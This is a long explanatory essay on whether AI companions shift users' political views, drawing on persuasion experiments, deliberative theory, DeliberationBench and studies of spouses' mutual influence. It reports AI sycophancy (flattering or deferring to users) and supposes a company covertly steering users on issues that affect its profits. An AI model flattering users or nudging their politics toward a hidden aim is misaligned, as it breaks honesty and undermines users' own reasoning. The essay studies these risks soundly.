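# How AI companions could shift users' political views through everyday conversation

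## AI companions, everyday talk and how opinion change is measured

An AI companion is any conversational AI that a person uses for company, emotional support or personal advice, whether a dedicated app such as Replika or a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. People who confide in an AI also talk with it about work, money, family and the news, and people form their political opinions partly through such talk. Social scientists have long studied how spouses, friends and roommates change each other's politics, and newer experiments measure how much a chatbot can change a person's opinion. The question of how a trusted AI might affect its users' views overlaps with both areas of research.

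In an invented example, a tenant whose rent has just gone up by $200 a month tells the chatbot she talks to most evenings that she doesn't know how she will cope. The chatbot replies that this sounds exhausting, that large landlords have been pushing rents up because they can, and that a cap on increases would protect people in her position. It then offers to go through her budget. She wanted sympathy and perhaps help with her budget, but she also got a cause (landlords) and a remedy (rent control), and voters disagree about both. The chatbot could have been just as warm while blaming the increase on a shortage of homes and local rules that block building, which would have favored different policies.

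Communication scholars call this framing. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined it as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more salient, so as to promote a particular problem definition, cause, moral judgment or remedy. A single sentence can promote several of these at once, and the speaker may not notice. Leaving something out can matter as much as including it. Entman's example comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the safe option was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it, but 22% did when the same outcome was described as 400 deaths.

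Rent suits the example because experts and the public disagree about why it is high. Elmendorf, Nall and Oklobdzija report in *What State Housing Policies Do Voters Want?* (2024) that economists largely agree local land-use rules are a major cause, while the public blames developers and landlords. In their survey of 5,000 urban and suburban Americans, support for price controls, housing subsidies and limits on Wall Street buyers was between 75% and 90%. *The Folk Economics of Housing* (2025), by the same three authors, found that people hold stable views about who is to blame but weak, unstable ones about whether more building would lower prices. The reply about landlords would therefore probably confirm what the tenant already thinks. The reply about building rules may shift her views more, because it addresses a belief that changes from one survey question to the next.

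Real chatbots give answers of this sort. A column on the news site Noozhawk quotes Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, as saying that most economists find rent control "ineffective or counterproductive" at bringing rents down, though it can protect existing tenants. Inside Housing's *How would ChatGPT fix the housing crisis?* includes a ChatGPT answer about Britain that lists rent control among the remedies. Because the questions and models differed, we can't infer from these answers which way either product leans. Such a lean is called slant, meaning a tilt toward one political side in what an AI says, emphasizes or omits. A reply can be slanted even if every sentence in it is accurate.

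Nobody in the rent exchange set out to persuade, and that may lower the tenant's guard. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) builds on persuasion knowledge theory, which holds that people resist once they recognize that someone is trying to persuade them. A tenant who hears only comfort has little reason to suspect persuasion. Her complaint is everyday political talk, meaning informal, unplanned conversation that touches on public matters, and a count of political conversations might miss it. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, classified user messages in 4.30 million conversations and found that people who bring political matters to AI mostly want information, a draft or help with a document, and state opinions far less often. Classifiers that read only the user's messages could miss a conversation where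 the user mentions a bill and the political content is in the reply.

### What makes an AI a companion

Some definitions of AI companions are based on the product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for chatbots "designed to engage emotionally with users", and *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) examines five apps marketed for companionship, though it acknowledges that some ChatGPT use also counts. A product-based definition suits a study of how companies design such apps, but it would leave out most of the conversations relevant to political influence. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults about using AI for company or emotional support; 68% reported general-purpose systems and 5% reported products built for the purpose. *Large Language Lovers*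 (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes people in lasting romantic or platonic relationships with chatbots not designed for romance.

The product label is also a poor predictor of how people use a chatbot. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) compared how 101 heavy users of ChatGPT and 101 heavy users of Replika ranked 16 roles for their chatbot. Replika users saw it mainly as a friend and ChatGPT users mainly as an assistant, but both groups ranked "advisor" high. Replika users felt more of the trust that lets a person admit their worst mistakes, but the two groups were nearly equal in the trust needed to take the chatbot's advice about school or work. A chatbot's remark about rent control would draw on this second kind of trust. The participants were volunteers who spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot, so they don't represent the average user.

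Defining companions by use also has a weakness, because it is unclear which uses should count. The Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in North Carolina counted adults as companion users if they had used a language model for any of seven purposes, including loneliness, personal advice, romantic chat and amusement. Someone who had only spent an evening asking for jokes would therefore count. The center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found that 27% of US adult internet users met this test. Of those, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented personas. Asking people for their main purpose, by contrast, counts too few. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), an academic study with the same title, 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their primary reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "romantic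 partner" to describe the relationship. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) defines companions by relational purpose and the settings that serve it, which is close to the definition by company, support and advice.

An AI companion writes a single answer, in one voice, for one person, whereas a conventional search engine gives a page of links to many publishers for the user to choose from.

The first trait is memory. Many chatbots store what users tell them and adapt later answers to it, which is known as personalization. One respondent told the Imagining the Digital Future Center that they trusted the AI because it "has learned me". But an AI can seem personalized even without access to earlier chats. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a model with or without this access. Among those without it, a relationship-seeking AI (one whose behavior is meant to build a bond, for example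 by showing feelings and disclosing things about itself) still seemed 13 points more personalized, on a scale of 0 to 100, than one that kept its distance.

The second trait is constant availability. Manoli and colleagues' participants valued a chatbot that was always there and never lost patience, which they could not expect of a friend. A user can therefore bring up a worry about rent every night for a month. The third trait is a warm manner, which the Bennett School's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn’t noticed* (2025) calls "emotional mimicry". The post, from a public policy school in Cambridge, argues that the traits that comfort users also make them prone to dependency.

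### Measuring a change of opinion

To find out whether the reply about landlords changed anyone's mind about rent control, researchers would usually run a randomized experiment. A computer randomly assigns each participant to a treatment group, which has the conversation, or a control group, which does not. The groups therefore start out alike on average, and news such as a rent strike affects both. If their views end up further apart than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to the conversation. Without a control group, a change in users' answers before and after the conversation could instead come from the news, or from the fact that people often answer the same question differently the second time.

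In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured opinion change with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement, talked with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The attitude shift is the treatment group's average final rating minus the control group's. If the treatment group ends at 58 on a scale of 0 to 100 and the control group at 50, the shift is 8 points. The shift is the same whether everyone moved by 8 points or one person in ten moved by 80 and the rest didn't move.

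"Points" can also refer to either a change in the average answer on a scale or a change in the percentage of people who support a policy. In the first experiment in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), some participants talked with a chatbot that argued for extending benefits to undocumented immigrants, while a control group watched an unrelated video. On an index of three questions, each with a five-point scale, the chatbot group ended 0.363 scale points higher, which is about 9 points on a scale of 0 to 100. On one of the three questions, about college tuition, the share of people in favor rose by about 13 percentage points.

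Persistence is the share of an attitude shift that researchers can still measure after a given time. Chen and colleagues measured an initial shift of 0.363 scale points, of which 0.206 remained five weeks later, a persistence of 57%. Hackenburg and colleagues found between 36% and 42% after one month. The gap between these results may mean little, because the topics and models differed and only 3,412 of Chen and colleagues' 5,198 participants answered the later survey. Each figure also rests on a single later measurement, which cannot show whether the remaining shift would have faded by the month after. The figures also don't show what happens when a user returns for another conversation the next evening.

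Some outcomes have no natural point scale because researchers combine several questionnaires to measure them. Researchers express changes in these outcomes in standard deviations, which measure how widely people spread around the average. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average. If opinions on rent control have a standard deviation of 25 points, a shift of 5 points is 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to ahead of about 58% of it. Kirk and colleagues report that people's emotional health was 0.06 standard deviations lower after a month of emotional conversations than after a month of political ones, equivalent to 1.5 points on the rent control scale. A shrinking standard deviation also shows that a population's views have become more alike, even if the average has not moved.

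All of this concerns answers to survey questions, which don't show whether people act differently. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) therefore measured behavior as well as attitudes, and found sizable effects on behavior too.

### Why agreement does not prove influence

People with close ties, meaning frequent contact and trust, tend to think alike. If a couple both favor rent control, one may have persuaded the other, which is influence. They may instead have already agreed when they met at a tenants' meeting, which is selection. Or a letter from the landlord they share may have led both of them to that view. Researchers can't tell these explanations apart by surveying the couple once. They learn more by following couples for years or by studying people matched by chance, such as roommates randomly assigned by a university.

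An AI and its user may also agree because the AI has adapted to the user. Sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, produces this kind of agreement. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey, 28% of companion users had given their chatbot instructions on how to treat and respond to them, and 35% said that it at times agrees with them too much. If the tenant and her chatbot agree about landlords, she may have set it up to agree with her, she may have persuaded it as they talked, or it may have changed her view. A researcher could see the agreement in logs of their conversations but couldn't tell from them how it came about.

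Kirk and colleagues ran one trial with a month of conversations and another with a single conversation, and gave everyone the chance to say goodbye to the AI at the end. People were about twice as likely to say goodbye after the month. The researchers did not attribute this difference to the longer contact, because they had not randomly assigned people to one trial or the other.

### From one remark to public opinion

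Political scientists already divide persuasion into steps. Chen and colleagues use a pair that goes back to John Zaller's work of 1992, in which a person must first receive a message and then accept it. For an AI companion it helps to divide more finely:

1. Politics comes up, often by way of something else, such as a rent bill.
2. The AI says something with a slant.
3. The user gives it weight, and does not skim past it to the budget.
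4. The user's view moves.
5. The change lasts or fades.
6. Many small changes add up across a population.

A weak link limits everything after it. If only one tenant in ten gives the remark any weight, the other nine drop out, however persuasive the remark was. For political campaigns, the weak link is the first one, getting voters to talk to a chatbot at all. Chen and colleagues estimate that a chatbot could win over a voter for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods, but they judge the ordinary methods far easier to scale because of this obstacle. Companions don't face it, because their users start the conversations themselves, though those conversations may never turn to politics.

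The sixth link depends on which way companions push users' views. If half of all companions blame landlords and half blame building rules, many people could change their minds without changing the national average. If nearly all companions give the same answer, small shifts add up and the spread of opinion may narrow. Companions that echo their users could instead push people further apart. Someone may also have chosen the companions' answer deliberately, without users knowing of their involvement.

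No body of research covers every step from everyday conversation with an AI companion to a change in political views. The work on couples, roommates and friends measures influence inside lasting relationships, but only between humans. The work on AI persuasion mostly measures the effect of one short conversation with a stranger. Conversations averaged 9 minutes in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments and 7 minutes in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, the median participant typed fewer than 100 words. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares AI with elite debaters, including four world champions. This is a demanding test of skill in argument, but a poor measure of how AI compares with the influence of a spouse.

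Among longer studies, *Talk2AI* (2026) followed 770 Italian adults through four waves of conversations with AI, and it criticizes the field for usually treating attitude change as a single end-point. Kirk and colleagues had participants talk with the same AI every weekday for four weeks. Some participants discussed British policy debates, but the main results concern attachment, wellbeing and beliefs about AI.

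The short experiments may understate a companion's influence because they leave out trust, repetition and conversation with no visible aim to persuade. They may also overstate it, because their models were instructed to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues found the models most effective when they packed the conversation with facts and evidence, but doubt that people would choose to sit through such conversations. A chatbot that mentions landlords while helping with a household budget is doing much less to persuade.

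## What everyday talk does in a democracy, and whether an AI can take part in it

In "Everyday Talk in the Deliberative System" (1999), the American political theorist Jane Mansbridge argued that everyday talk, such as the tenant's complaint about her rent, matters to democracy even if it never reaches the city council or a newspaper. Deliberation means weighing reasons together before deciding something, and theorists had looked for it mainly in parliaments, courts and public meetings. Mansbridge put these at one end of a range that runs through the media, interest groups and activists to conversation between couples, friends and colleagues. She called this whole network, in which a society reaches decisions through talk, the deliberative system.

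### Why private talk counts

Private talk belongs to this system partly because it can settle public questions that no legislature takes up. Mansbridge gives the example of "male chauvinist", a term that entered ordinary speech through conversations between feminist activists and other people. A woman who used it in a quarrel about housework was asking her husband to justify an arrangement he had taken for granted. Many such quarrels, all uncoordinated, could change what couples considered fair. GovLoop's *Book Club Week 5*, a summary of the essay on a website for public servants, adds that feminism would have developed very differently if these discussions had moved to legislative hearings and televised debates.

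Mansbridge considers an issue political if the public ought to discuss it as part of some collective decision, however informal, even if no government will ever act on it. The tenant can raise, in one sentence, both the private matter of how to fit a higher rent into her budget and the public matter of who should bear the cost of a housing shortage. An AI that declined to discuss parties and candidates would therefore still take part in many political conversations.

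Mansbridge judged everyday talk by standards that other theorists had written for formal assemblies. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson asked for publicity (people give their reasons openly), accountability (decision-makers owe a justification to the people affected) and reciprocity (those people could accept the justification). Joshua Cohen's standards included freedom from threats, equal power and voice, and outcomes that depend only on the reasons people offer. Mansbridge wanted the system as a whole to move toward these standards, but she applied them more loosely to conversation.

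She had several reasons for this. People often can't put a thought into acceptable form at first, and they need "spaces, such as the arms of a best friend", where they can say something harsh and rework it before others hear it. People with little power may also have to be rude to be heard at all. GovLoop illustrates the point with a fictional engineering department discussing student recruitment. Larry, the chair, argues that few women enter because few are qualified. In the coffee break, his colleague and old friend Elizabeth tells him to get over his male chauvinism, which breaks the meeting's rule against labeling people. He is about to laugh it off when he sees how angry she is. He thinks it over and changes his vote.

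In Mansbridge's view, everyday talk works well if it helps people understand themselves and their surroundings better, and helps them change in ways that are good for them and for society. She accepted that these goals can conflict. Owen and Smith, two political theorists, doubt that the systemic approach still expresses the ideal of deliberative democracy. If theorists judge only the whole system, they could call it healthy even though its citizens hardly ever reason with one another. AI makes this doubt more pressing, because a country where everyone discussed politics with a well-informed chatbot instead of their neighbors might still count as healthy when judged as a whole.

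### How conversation forms opinions

In *Bridging the Spheres*, Wyatt, Katz and Kim (2000) surveyed Americans to see whether ordinary talk goes together with better-formed opinions. They asked how often and how freely people talked about nine topics, including government, the economy, religion and family matters, in places such as home, work and civic organizations. They left the word "politics" out of their questions to learn whether people treat crime or schools as political subjects. Respondents felt free to discuss all nine topics and talked about most of them chiefly at home and at work. In most of these places, people who had more political conversations also had higher-quality opinions, by the researchers' measures, and participated more in politics.

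These are correlations, and people with well-developed opinions may simply enjoy airing them. In the theory behind the work, though, talk comes first. In 1999, Kim, Wyatt and Katz drew on the French sociologist Gabriel Tarde, who thought that newspapers give people topics and that conversation turns those topics into opinions. Wyatt and colleagues also cite research suggesting that conversation helps people connect their own problems with society's. The tenant makes this connection when the chatbot's reply links her bill to landlords or building rules. Pamela Conover and Donald Searing, political scientists who study everyday political talk as part of Mansbridge's system, distinguish it from formal deliberation, so a chat over dinner can be worth something without resembling a parliamentary debate.

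### Talk that seeks understanding, and talk that seeks an effect

A conversation can change someone's opinion without being deliberation. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas distinguished communicative action, in which people talk to reach an understanding, from strategic action, in which they talk to produce an effect. A person who wants to reach an understanding implicitly claims that what they say is true, that it is right by norms both sides share, and that they mean it. The listener may challenge any of these claims, and the speaker then owes reasons. A strategic speaker chooses words for their effect, and sometimes has to hide the purpose because the words wouldn't work if the listener knew it. Suppose a tenant's friend blames the landlord because she believes the landlord is at fault. The tenant can argue with her. If the friend wants to recruit the tenant for a rent strike and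 doesn't say so, the tenant can still argue about landlords but not about the friend's reason for the remark.

Chatbots fit this distinction awkwardly. The tenant can dispute the truth or fairness of what a chatbot tells her, and it will usually give reasons. Its sincerity is harder to judge, since philosophers disagree about whether a language model believes anything. Developers also train models partly on people's ratings of answers, so a reply may take the form it does because earlier raters liked similar replies. This can happen without anyone wanting the tenant to favor rent control. Training has still shaped the reply to win approval, and the tenant can't question that the way she could question a friend's motives. The models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments are a much clearer case of strategic talk, because they were instructed to persuade.

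In *Por que a conversação não é a alma da democracia?*, the Portuguese version of a 1997 essay, the sociologist Michael Schudson (2001) argues that conversation is not the soul of democracy. He separates sociable conversation, which people enjoy for its own sake and which aristocracies prized more than democracies did, from problem-solving conversation, in which people with different values have to settle something. He sees problem-solving conversation as the democratic form, and as uncomfortable. Part of his evidence comes from Mansbridge's earlier research on town meetings in Vermont. Residents told her they stayed away because people might laugh at them. At three of the meetings, women made up 49% of those attending but started none of the controversial exchanges.

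Because of this discomfort, Schudson thinks rules matter more than spontaneity. At the 1787 convention that wrote the US Constitution, a delegate could speak a second time on a question only after everyone else who wanted to speak had done so. The delegates also rejected a proposal to record their votes by name, partly because a recorded vote would make it harder for a man to change his mind. Schudson contrasts these debates with a breakfast scene by the playwright Harold Pinter, in which a husband and wife sort out which flower in their garden is the honeysuckle. They take turns, exchange information and clear up a mistake, but neither gives a reason that bears on public life. He concludes that democratic institutions teach people to converse democratically, and that conversation alone does not produce those institutions.

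An evening with an AI companion is much more like Pinter's breakfast than the convention. Yet Schudson also regards talk among like-minded people as necessary, because it lets them try out ideas with little risk and may prepare them for harder exchanges. Mansbridge says something similar about the best friend. Peter Dahlgren, a media scholar at Lund University, also considers whether deliberative talk is part of ordinary conversation or a special way of interacting. How much comfortable talk with an AI companion contributes to democracy depends a good deal on whether it leads people to those harder exchanges.

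### Whether an AI can be a partner in deliberation

The hopeful view is that an AI might ease some of the worries that keep people silent. Wyatt and colleagues report earlier surveys in the United States and Israel in which people felt "very free" to speak at home but only "somewhat free" at work or in civic meetings. Worry about offending others was among the main restraints. A chatbot can't be offended as a neighbor can, does not laugh at a basic question about property tax, and will explain the answer a fourth time. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI can lower such barriers by summarizing complicated policy debates, translating, and helping people say what they mean. They are writing about purpose-built discussion platforms rather than companions, but they endorse the view that language models should be kept at a distance from formal decisions while strengthening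 the informal settings where citizens find information and form groups.

Reciprocity at first seems to be the standard an AI meets best, because it can, when asked, state the landlord's case in terms a landlord would recognize. The tenant's best friend may be unwilling or unable to do that. But reciprocity also requires that each side can persuade the other with reasons. If a sycophantic model drops its claim as soon as the tenant sounds annoyed, it has not weighed her objection, and she doesn't learn whether the objection was good. Enríquez and colleagues list sycophancy among the main problems for democratic uses of AI and point out that users may prefer validation to challenge. A model that keeps its position when it has the better argument would come closer to the standard, though users might find it less pleasant to talk to.

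Mutual respect takes more than a polite tone. Larry reconsiders because he respects Elizabeth and sees that she is angry enough to risk their friendship by saying so. An AI companion that accused him of chauvinism would not be risking a friendship, and he could tell it to change its tone. The user also doesn't have to show respect in return, and someone who talks politics mainly with a partner that is never tired or insulted gets little practice in putting up with people who are. But a tenant who has vented to a chatbot may be calmer when she meets her landlord, which would be a gain in mutual respect.

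Mansbridge thought that private talk sometimes needs protection from accountability so that people can try out ideas. That protection suits the tenant, who may say something unfair about landlords that she would not repeat in public, but it suits the company behind her chatbot much less well. A friend who says something foolish about rent influences a few people, who can bring it up again the next day. A company whose model gives similar answers to millions of users is more like a broadcaster. Broadcasters face public criticism because everyone can hear what they put out, but critics cannot see what a chatbot says in private chats. The loose standards for kitchen talk make sense when there are many separate speakers, but a handful of companies supply most chatbots.

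On freedom, an AI seems to do better than many human partners. It can't fire the tenant, divorce her or raise her rent, and she can close the app, so it easily meets Cohen's requirement that nobody face threats or force. The philosopher Philip Pettit has a more demanding idea of domination, on which a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with them at will, even if they never do. The company can change the companion's memory, manner or opinions overnight without asking her, and this power matters more the more she relies on the companion. Enríquez and colleagues' principle of agency also rules out technology that distorts the information people need or presses them toward particular conclusions. A hidden political aim would break this principle even if the companion was kind.

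An AI also has no stake in the outcome, since it pays no rent and will not live under the policy it recommends. That is a limitation if, as *AI and Democratic Publics* (Farrell and Han, 2025) argues, democracy depends on groups with lasting interests that expect to meet again, and so have reason to bargain and to accept losing today. The paper describes the dispute over an American algorithm for allocating donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the dispute at first, then had to share it with patients and donors' families, and the parties took ten years to reach a compromise that most of them could live with. A chatbot could have explained every proposal to every patient, and having nothing to gain might have helped it mediate, but it could not have given up anything in return for a concession. The company behind it has interests, such as keeping its users, but they differ from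 those of a tenant or a landlord.

The last question is whether the talk reaches other people, since otherwise it would not be part of a system. A friend who hears about the $200 increase may mention it to someone in the same building, and three tenants may discover that they have the same landlord. Farrell and Han, following the philosopher John Dewey, say that a public forms when people recognize a shared problem and act together on it. An AI companion may hear the same complaint from all three tenants, but it will not normally tell any of them about the others. Privacy is a good reason for this, but it means that one model gives explanations to many users who don't learn about each other's experiences unless they share them themselves.

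Platforms built for deliberation handle this better. Enríquez and colleagues describe Pol.is, which groups participants' opinions in real time so that people can see where they agree. They warn that such summaries can lose minority views. An ordinary companion could help more simply, by suggesting that the tenant talk to her neighbors and helping her write the notice for the hallway. This would help her prepare for deliberation, even if the companion is a poor substitute for the other people involved. But if the chat relieves her enough that she stays home, the other tenants lose an ally, and she hears less from people who disagree with her.

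### DeliberationBench: comparing AI talk with deliberative polls

Another approach looks at where users' opinions end up rather than at what kind of partner an AI is. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) aims to tell good influence from bad without deciding which policies people ought to support. It takes its standard from deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens on a set of proposals and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the proposals in small groups with people who may disagree, question experts from competing sides, and answer the survey again. The average change is an estimate of how public opinion would move if people had the time and information to think an issue over.

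*DeliberationBench* uses 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, with 2,460 participants in total. Half of the twelve topics concerned national policy, such as taxes, benefits, energy and voting, and half concerned how chatbots should behave. The proposals include monthly grants of $1,000 to all adults and an end to greenhouse gas emissions from coal by 2035. For each proposal, the polls supplied the average change in support on a scale of 0 to 10.

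An experiment with 4,088 American adults then produced a comparable figure for AI. Each participant rated the proposals on one topic, chatted with one of six models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, and then rated the proposals again. Three quarters of the participants, chosen at random, discussed their topic with the model, while the rest talked with it about travel. The conversations lasted 10 minutes on average. The models had no instruction to persuade, which makes these conversations more like ordinary use than those in most persuasion experiments.

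If talking with AI changes people's views the way deliberation does, the proposals that gained support in the polls should also tend to gain support after the chats. Hewitt and colleagues found this pattern for both sets of topics. If there were no real relationship, a link as strong as theirs would turn up by chance about 2% of the time for national policy and 1% for chatbot policy. People who had talked about travel showed no sign of the pattern, so it came from discussing the issue and not from using a chatbot or answering the survey twice. It also held within groups defined by party and by initial opinion. The six models had very similar effects, even though participants liked some much more than others. All six date from 2025, and the researchers call the result a snapshot.

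About 44% of those who discussed their topic said the chat had changed their views. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on national policy and 1.30 on chatbot policy. These averages count movement in either direction and include ordinary inconsistency between two answers, so they are not attitude shifts.

Unlike the polls, the chats did not reduce disagreement. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but was practically unchanged after the chats (0.03 points wider, well within chance). The spread of opinion, measured by the standard deviation, fell by 0.13 in the polls and rose by about 0.1 after the chats, though the difference between the chat and travel groups fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain why the chats and the polls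 differed, since a chatbot is more likely than a political opponent to tell people what they want to hear, but they did not test this.

Even if a future model matched the polls perfectly, its influence could still be illegitimate. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt concede that a model could move people in the "right" direction with faulty arguments or by presenting only one side. They treat a match as mild reassurance and a zero or negative correlation as a warning, and they advise developers not to train models toward a higher score. Their standard also rests on assumptions about the polls, because someone has to choose the experts and the briefing materials, and another random sample might have changed its mind differently.

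Better polls would not remove a more basic problem. People trust a deliberative poll because participants hear from opponents, question rival experts and can inspect the materials. A chatbot that produces the same average change in opinion does so without these safeguards. In the same way, a judge who guessed every verdict correctly without hearing the defense would not have given the defendants fair trials.

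An average over 65 proposals can also hide a slant on one of them. A company could steer users on the one issue that affects its profits while its model follows the polls closely on the others. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating each large difference, especially any that would benefit the developer. This would catch steering on an issue a poll has covered, but polls cover few issues and go out of date. The researchers left out immigration, for example, because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. Their participants also knew they were there to discuss a policy, unlike the tenant who mentions her rent to a companion.

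## How much spouses, roommates and friends change each other's politics

Couples agree about politics far more often than they would by chance. The University of Michigan's *Love aligns most couples share political beliefs but few bridge partisan divide* (2024) reports that psychologists who analyzed data from more than 4,000 people found different party affiliations in 23% of couples. Fewer than 8% of couples paired a Democrat with a Republican. If each party were supported by 40% of men and 40% of women, and couples formed at random, 32% of couples would be Democrat-Republican pairs.

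Selection, influence and shared circumstances, such as a mortgage, can all contribute to this agreement. Only influence helps much in predicting how a trusted AI might affect a user's views, because a chatbot doesn't share the user's circumstances. Researchers have disagreed for decades about how much of the agreement comes from influence.

### Choosing a like-minded partner

Some of the best evidence that people pair up with those who already share their politics comes from couples who had not yet moved in together. Iyengar, Konitzer and Tedin, in *The Home as a Political Fortress*, searched national voter files for likely couples who had separate addresses in 2014 and shared one in 2016. While they lived apart, 64.7% matched, meaning both were Democrats, both Republicans or both independents. Once they lived together, the share rose only 3 percentage points, to 67.7%.

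The first figure may include some influence, because most people date before they share an address. Iyengar and colleagues acknowledge that the partner who is more eager to marry may adopt the other's politics before the wedding. Voter records can also miss changes of opinion, since people don't always update their registration. Even so, a few months of dating seem unlikely to account for most of the agreement.

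Iyengar and colleagues found little evidence that couples match on politics by accident, either because they chose each other for something related to it or because everyone nearby votes the same way. The new couples matched less often on education (56.0%) than on party. In the most politically mixed zip codes, where people could easily have met a partner from the other side, nearly 80% of couples still agreed. John Alford and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2011, using data from the mid-1980s on twins and their relatives. According to Iyengar and colleagues' summary of that work, spouses were already much alike early in marriage, and shared religion, churchgoing and education did not explain the similarity.

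Political matching has also become more common. Among recently married couples, 54.3% agreed on party in 1973, compared with 73.9% of a similar group in 2014. Iyengar and colleagues attribute the increase to growing hostility between the parties, which makes a partner from the other side less attractive. Couples who agree from the start have less to persuade each other about, so a study of recent marriages could find little influence even if spouses were as persuasive as ever.

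Older couples matched more often than young ones, at 82.3% when the younger partner was at least 45 and 72.1% when the younger partner was 25 or under. Decades of influence could produce this gap, but so could divorce among mismatched couples or a difference between generations. Miculka and Imhoff (2026), in *Dyadic Dynamic in Generalized Political Attitudes*, avoided this problem by surveying the same couples twice, in two samples that began with 249 and 312 couples. They measured broad outlooks such as authoritarianism and belief in conspiracies. Partners resembled each other in all of them but did not become more alike. Only 76 couples in the smaller sample answered the second time, so it had little power to detect a slow change.

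People who share a party may still disagree on policy. *Two Become One* (Osborn and Mendez, 2011) used a 1996 election survey from Indianapolis and St. Louis to compare married couples with other pairs of people who discussed politics. Spouses talked about policy issues more often but were no more likely to agree on them. They did agree more often on whom to vote for as president, though they didn't perceive that they agreed. Spouses may have come to agree more on policy since then. In a 2015 survey, Iyengar and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.83 between spouses' answers on ten policy issues, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. But participants had recruited their own spouses, and some couples could have filled in the survey side by side.

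### Growing alike over a marriage

The main evidence that spouses converge comes from surveys of Americans who finished high school in 1965 and their spouses. *Political Similarity and Influence between Husbands and Wives* (Jennings and Stoker, 2001) uses the surveys from 1973, 1982 and 1997. In the 150 couples who took part all three times, the correlation between husband and wife on party identification rose from 0.34 to 0.47 and then to 0.54. By 1997, these couples had been married for 28 years on average. They also grew more alike in general ideology and on racial policy, but less alike on gender equality, where the correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.15.

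Couples can converge without persuading each other, for instance if both turn against taxes when their income rises. Jennings and Stoker therefore built a model that predicts a wife's later opinion from her own earlier opinion, her husband's later opinion and events in between. These events included changes in family income, buying a home, the birth of a child, and the wife starting or leaving a job. A matching equation predicts the husband's opinion, so the model allows each spouse to influence the other.

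Between 1973 and 1982, husbands' influence on their wives' party identification was 0.39, and wives' influence on their husbands' was 0.32. On a scale from 0 (strong Democrat) to 100 (strong Republican), a wife who was at 0 in 1973 and whose husband was at 100 in 1982 would score 39 points higher in 1982 than a similar wife whose husband was at 0. This is a very large effect, though it covers nine years of marriage and the widest possible disagreement.

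The estimate depends on an assumption that the data can't confirm. To separate a husband's influence on his wife from hers on him, the model assumes that his 1973 opinion affects her 1982 opinion only through his own 1982 opinion. The estimate would be wrong if he persuaded her in 1975 and later changed his own mind, or if something the model omits, such as a new circle of friends, changed both their opinions. Couples who divorced also dropped out of the study, and they may have influenced each other least.

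Other results from the same surveys make it plausible that spouses have some influence on each other. In 1997, men who had stayed single voted more Republican than women who had stayed single, by 37 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Among people in long marriages, the gap between men and women was 6 points. Jennings and Stoker take this as a sign that spouses draw each other's politics closer together, but the single group had only 82 people, and people who never marry may differ in other ways from those who do.

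In each survey, about 10% of these couples said they never talked about politics, about 75% said they did so seldom or occasionally, and about 15% said frequently. Jennings and Stoker note that spouses often talk in "fragments, side comments, and casual observations". If spouses did influence each other this much, they did it largely through remarks like those a chatbot might make about a rent bill.

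Researchers disagree about selection and convergence partly because they studied different periods. Jennings and Stoker's couples married when barely half of newlyweds shared a party, which left plenty of room to converge. Iyengar and colleagues studied people who had mostly sorted themselves before they met. Neither result rules out that when one partner changes their mind today, the other follows. To test that, researchers need to survey the same couples repeatedly.

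### Ten years of New Zealand couples

*Intimate Partners' Political Influence* (Fluit, Overall and colleagues, 2025) analyzed data from 2013 to 2022 on 1,613 male-female couples in an annual national survey in New Zealand. Participants rated how strongly they opposed or supported each of six parties on a scale from 1 to 7. The parties were National (the main center-right party), Labour (the main center-left party) and four smaller ones: the Greens, Te Pāti Māori (Indigenous rights), New Zealand First (nationalist and populist) and ACT (libertarian).

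Earlier researchers had shown that a person's support for a party predicts their partner's support at the next survey. Alan Zuckerman and colleagues found this among British and German couples and concluded that people respond to their partners' politics. But the pattern can arise without any influence. Suppose a man's ratings of Labour vary randomly around 6 and his wife's vary randomly around 5. His rating this year will help to predict hers next year because both reflect the couple's steady views of Labour, even if neither spouse has ever changed the other's mind.

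Fluit and colleagues removed this problem by using a random intercepts cross-lagged panel model, which splits each rating into the person's stable level, roughly their usual rating over the years, and that year's deviation from it. A woman who usually gives National a 3 and gives it a 4 this year has a deviation of +1. Partners' stable levels were very similar, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.75 depending on the party, but the model doesn't count this similarity as influence.

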